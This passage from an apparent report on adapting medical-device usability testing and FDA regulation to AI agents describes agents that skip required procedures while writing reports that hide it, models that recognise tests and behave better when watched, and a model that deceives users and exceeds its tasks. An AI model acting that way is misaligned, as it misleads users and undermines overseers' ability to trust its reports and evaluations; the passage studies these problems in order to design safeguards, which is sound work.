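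Once the batch tool is gone, an agent that finishes the job has to read the files one by one. The result therefore resembles the effect of a device that nobody can use twice, and it doesn't show that the model has become more willing to follow procedures. Llama, at only 24%, apparently left most of the files unread. Shin concludes in the abstract that the environment, not the weights, causes the gap, but concedes in the body of the paper that Llama's preference for delegating may come partly from its weights.

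Another task had no batch tool to remove. Shin told the agents to scan documents for personal data and mask it before doing any analysis, and they followed this order in only 4% of cases. When Shin asked them to record a reason for each decision, compliance was 97%. An operator who needs personal data masked could use ordinary software to do it before any document reaches the agent.

Shin explains the pattern mathematically. Suppose training uses a reward R(y) that depends only on the text y a model writes, while the user's benefit U(b) depends on the model's actions b. Two versions of a model that write the same report earn the same reward even if only one followed the procedure, though the user's benefit may differ greatly between them. Such training therefore does not reward following the procedure. To conclude that models will skip it, Shin must also assume that training favours shortcuts.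 The premise that reward depends only on text does not hold for the many agents that developers also train on whether their actions complete a task, but a reward for completing the task would not check whether they followed the procedure either.

A second theorem holds that nobody can detect the gap from the text alone. It assumes that whatever the text fails to predict about the actions is statistically independent of the text, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The test with human readers is more persuasive. Nine people read the agents' replies without the logs, and their majority verdict identified none of the 15 compliant sessions. Operators should keep the log of tool calls and not rely on an agent's account of its own work.

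The study has one author, its tasks were artificial, and newer models have since replaced the ones it used. As Shin acknowledges, the ability to delegate is often the reason for deploying an agent, so an operator can't simply remove every tool that allows a shortcut.

### A product with no fixed use

A use specification starts from what a device is for, but a general-purpose assistant has many uses. It may draft a contract or suggest names for a dog, and output that suits one task may be wrong for the other.

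In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often such mismatches cause harm. They asked 202 workers which traits an AI system should have for tasks they knew well, using twelve pairs of opposites such as "imaginative" and "practical". They then used GPT-5, a language model, to assess from news reports of workplace incidents whether the system had shown the unwanted trait and whether the incident would have happened without it. By this method, 179 of 214 incidents (84%) involved a mismatch.

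That figure is probably too high. If a judge had an independent 14% chance of wrongly finding a mismatch in each of the twelve pairs, it would find at least one in 84% of incidents (1 − 0.86^12). The researchers validated GPT-5's judgement of which incidents happened at work against human ratings, but deciding what would have happened with a different system is much harder. The study is still a useful warning to anyone writing a specification for a general-purpose product, because incidents involving "imaginative" systems became more common as generative AI spread.

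An agent with 20 tools that takes ten steps can call them in 20^10 sequences, or about ten trillion, so nobody can list its tasks as the FDA lists the seven steps of a blood glucose test. The list of its irreversible actions is much shorter. An operator can start with those and work backwards, as in a fault tree analysis, asking what might lead the agent to send a payment or delete a record. The operator can also narrow the deployment to a fixed use, as the clinics did when they allowed the language model only to rank messages.

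### Models that change or recognise a test

Device makers can spend months preparing a summative test because the product will stay on sale for years, but the supplier of an AI model may replace it within months. In the recall study described earlier, the median time to a recall was 458 days, and many models will have been replaced by the time such slow problems are found. A long record of safe use may therefore come from a version that has since been replaced. An operator can repeat automated tests quickly, but a test with fifteen nurses takes longer, so the operator has to choose which human tests to repeat.

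A harder problem is that an AI system may recognise the test. People in a usability test know they are being watched and may be unusually careful, but the infusion pump works as usual. Since 2025, AI developers and outside researchers have reported that advanced models can often distinguish tests from real use. Some models write in their reasoning that a scenario looks like a test. In some experiments, models behaved better when they did so, and misbehaved more often when researchers suppressed the internal signs of recognition.

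Suppose an agent exceeds its instructions in 5% of real tasks but in only 0.5% of the tests it recognises, and it recognises 80% of tests. The measured rate will be:

0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.4%

The real rate is more than three times as high. Running 10,000 tests instead of 100 would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. Recognizing a test can also make the measured rate too high, because a model that treats a database as fake may delete it more readily than it would a real one.

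Making a test more like real work helps, as it does with human participants, but a tester can't be sure the imitation has succeeded. Evidence from actual use partly avoids this problem. The clinics could add an invented emergency to a live queue, as they might to check whether nurses are still alert. They should also prefer safeguards that don't depend on the agent's good behaviour. For example, an account without permission to delete records gives the same protection whether or not the model recognises a test.

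### When the fault is in the model

Some failures would occur in almost any setting where a model is used. For example, a developer might test a new model before release and find that it deceives users and goes beyond its assigned tasks more often than the previous version did.

A clearer screen or better staffing would not adequately remedy deception. Tight permissions could limit how far a deceptive model strayed from its task, but they would not make its reports reliable, and many other safeguards depend on those reports. The clinics also could not find this fault by observing their own staff. Only a developer can examine a model's training and internal workings in detail or decline to release it.

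The usability procedure still helps locate a fault. If several different models make the same mistake with one badly written tool, the tool is the likely cause. If one model makes the mistake with many tools and other models don't, the operator should suspect the model.

### The FDA's discussion paper

*Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, is the most developed official attempt to address some of these problems. It has no legal force and does not discuss whether the FDA would need new powers. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, so the agency wrote the paper with little experience of such products.

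In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) compares the FDA paper's two scales, independence and the consequences of a wrong output, to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971. Independence corresponds to probability because errors are more likely to cause harm when nobody oversees the system. It is also easier to establish than probability, which is an advantage of the FDA's version. An administrator can look up what an agent's account permits but can't know in advance how often the agent will make a mistake.

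How independently an AI system acts is an imperfect proxy for the probability of harm, because supervisors often miss errors. An agent that moves appointments on its own, with an easy way to reverse each change, could be safer than one that writes letters for a tired doctor to approve by the hundred.

The FDA is considering a approach to testing before sale that it calls competency assessment, which borrows from how doctors qualify. A maker would run standard tests of knowledge and safety, then confirm the results with methods such as silent running, actors playing patients, or studies in real clinics. DHInsights quotes the agency's reasoning that "it may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input" and compares this with medical students, who are not examined on every case they will meet.

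The comparison with doctors is only partly convincing. A student who can diagnose a difficult case of pneumonia can almost certainly recognise an easy one, but a language model's abilities are less even. A model can also be replaced overnight by a version that has the same name but behaves differently. The second stage is more valuable because it can include real users and their workflow. The chatbots that failed with the British public would have passed a test of the models alone.

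Lenz also objects that the paper does not explain how makers should set the criteria that a device must meet. She thinks this question should come before any discussion of test methods. The criteria for a device with one purpose follow from its use specification, but the maker of an assistant that answers whatever people ask would first have to decide which uses to support.

The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this trade before but, in her experience, has been reluctant to make it. The trade is reasonable for frequent errors that staff can correct, such as a badly worded summary, but much less attractive for rare errors that cause lasting harm, because monitoring would detect them only after someone had been hurt.

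In the paper, the FDA asks for advice on agents but proposes no separate rules for them. The law firm Covington points out in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the paper also leaves open which functions count as medical devices. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but wants the FDA not to apply them to software outside the legal definition of a device. That limit follows from the law, but it could exclude a general-purpose assistant that someone asks about a sudden headache. Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away, since the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and its main guidance years later.

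### Acceptable misalignment

van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, start from a broader question, which is what to do if nobody can make a system fully aligned. They argue that nobody can, because people disagree about who should choose a system's values and which values to include, values change over time, and engineers can't encode them completely. Developers should therefore stop treating maximum alignment as the goal and ask when the remaining risk is acceptable.

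Their answer has three conditions. The risk must be limited, which depends on its probability and severity, the number and vulnerability of the people exposed, and whether the harm is reversible. It must be justified to the people who bear it, and the judgement must stay open to revision. They compare this with a playground, where children will fall whatever the designer does, but a soft surface and a low climbing frame keep the injuries minor.

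Device makers will recognise residual risk from ISO 14971. Van Lier and colleagues' more original idea is context alignment, in which a group that includes practitioners, regulators and social scientists compares what a system can do with its planned role and setting. The group lists what could go wrong, then accepts the risk, rejects the deployment or sets conditions. This resembles a use specification followed by a risk analysis, but people other than the maker decide what is acceptable. For example, a supplier could not class an awkward habit among nurses as abnormal use without anyone objecting.

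An operator should adapt a workplace to an AI system only if the system is the best option for the job, because the adaptation costs money and can burden the staff. For example, a clinic that considers darkening a room for an eye-screening program should first ask whether the program works better than the existing service.

The argument against maximising alignment is less convincing. Even if perfect alignment is impossible, a model that deceives its users less often leaves less risk for everyone else to manage. The three conditions also have no thresholds, so two groups could apply them to the same system and reach opposite decisions. A company in a hurry might use the phrase "acceptable misalignment" to excuse a fault it could have fixed, although the paper requires reducing risk as far as reasonably possible first.

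Van Lier and colleagues wrote the framework for robots that keep learning after release, and leave systems based on language models to future work. The framework relies on people roughly predicting what a machine can do from its body and surroundings, as they do with animals. A dog's owner knows that the dog may bite but can't open a locked door. A chat window gives no such clues, and a software update can add abilities overnight. An agent's closest equivalent to a body is its set of permissions, which an operator can inspect and restrict.

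They would also have organisations try a system before individuals use it at home. Companies largely skipped that stage with general-purpose chatbots by releasing them directly to the public. Operators such as the clinics can still follow this order by letting staff use an agent before patients do.

### An agent for the four clinics

The clinics can begin with what the agent could do and whether anyone could undo it:

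| Action | Can someone undo it? | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply | Yes, until someone sends it | Allowed |
| Book an appointment | Usually, if staff notice in time | Allowed in free slots, up to a daily limit |
| Send a reply | No, because the patient may act on it | Only after a nurse approves |
| Change a patient's list of medicines | Not reliably, because a doctor may prescribe from it first | None |
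| Delete a message | Only from a backup | None |

Approval takes time that the nurses may not have. Nurses already spend two minutes on each message. If checking a draft adds another minute, 200 drafts a day add 3 hours and 20 minutes of work. On an ordinary weekday with a full team, the three nurses have 1 hour and 20 minutes to spare between them. The clinics could start with 80 drafts a day, or limit the agent to bookings, where a mistake is easier to reverse.

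Silent running is harder with an agent than with a ranking program. The clinics could record the first action the agent proposes for each message, but its next action depends on the result of the first, and a blocked action has no real result. To test longer tasks, they need a copy of the booking and records systems, filled with realistic cases, where the agent can act without affecting anyone. They should then make some tools fail, for example by having the booking system return an empty calendar, and check what the agent does next.

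They should also tie each permission to the model version they tested. When the supplier installs a new version, the agent would go back to drafting replies and could book appointments again only after passing the same tests.
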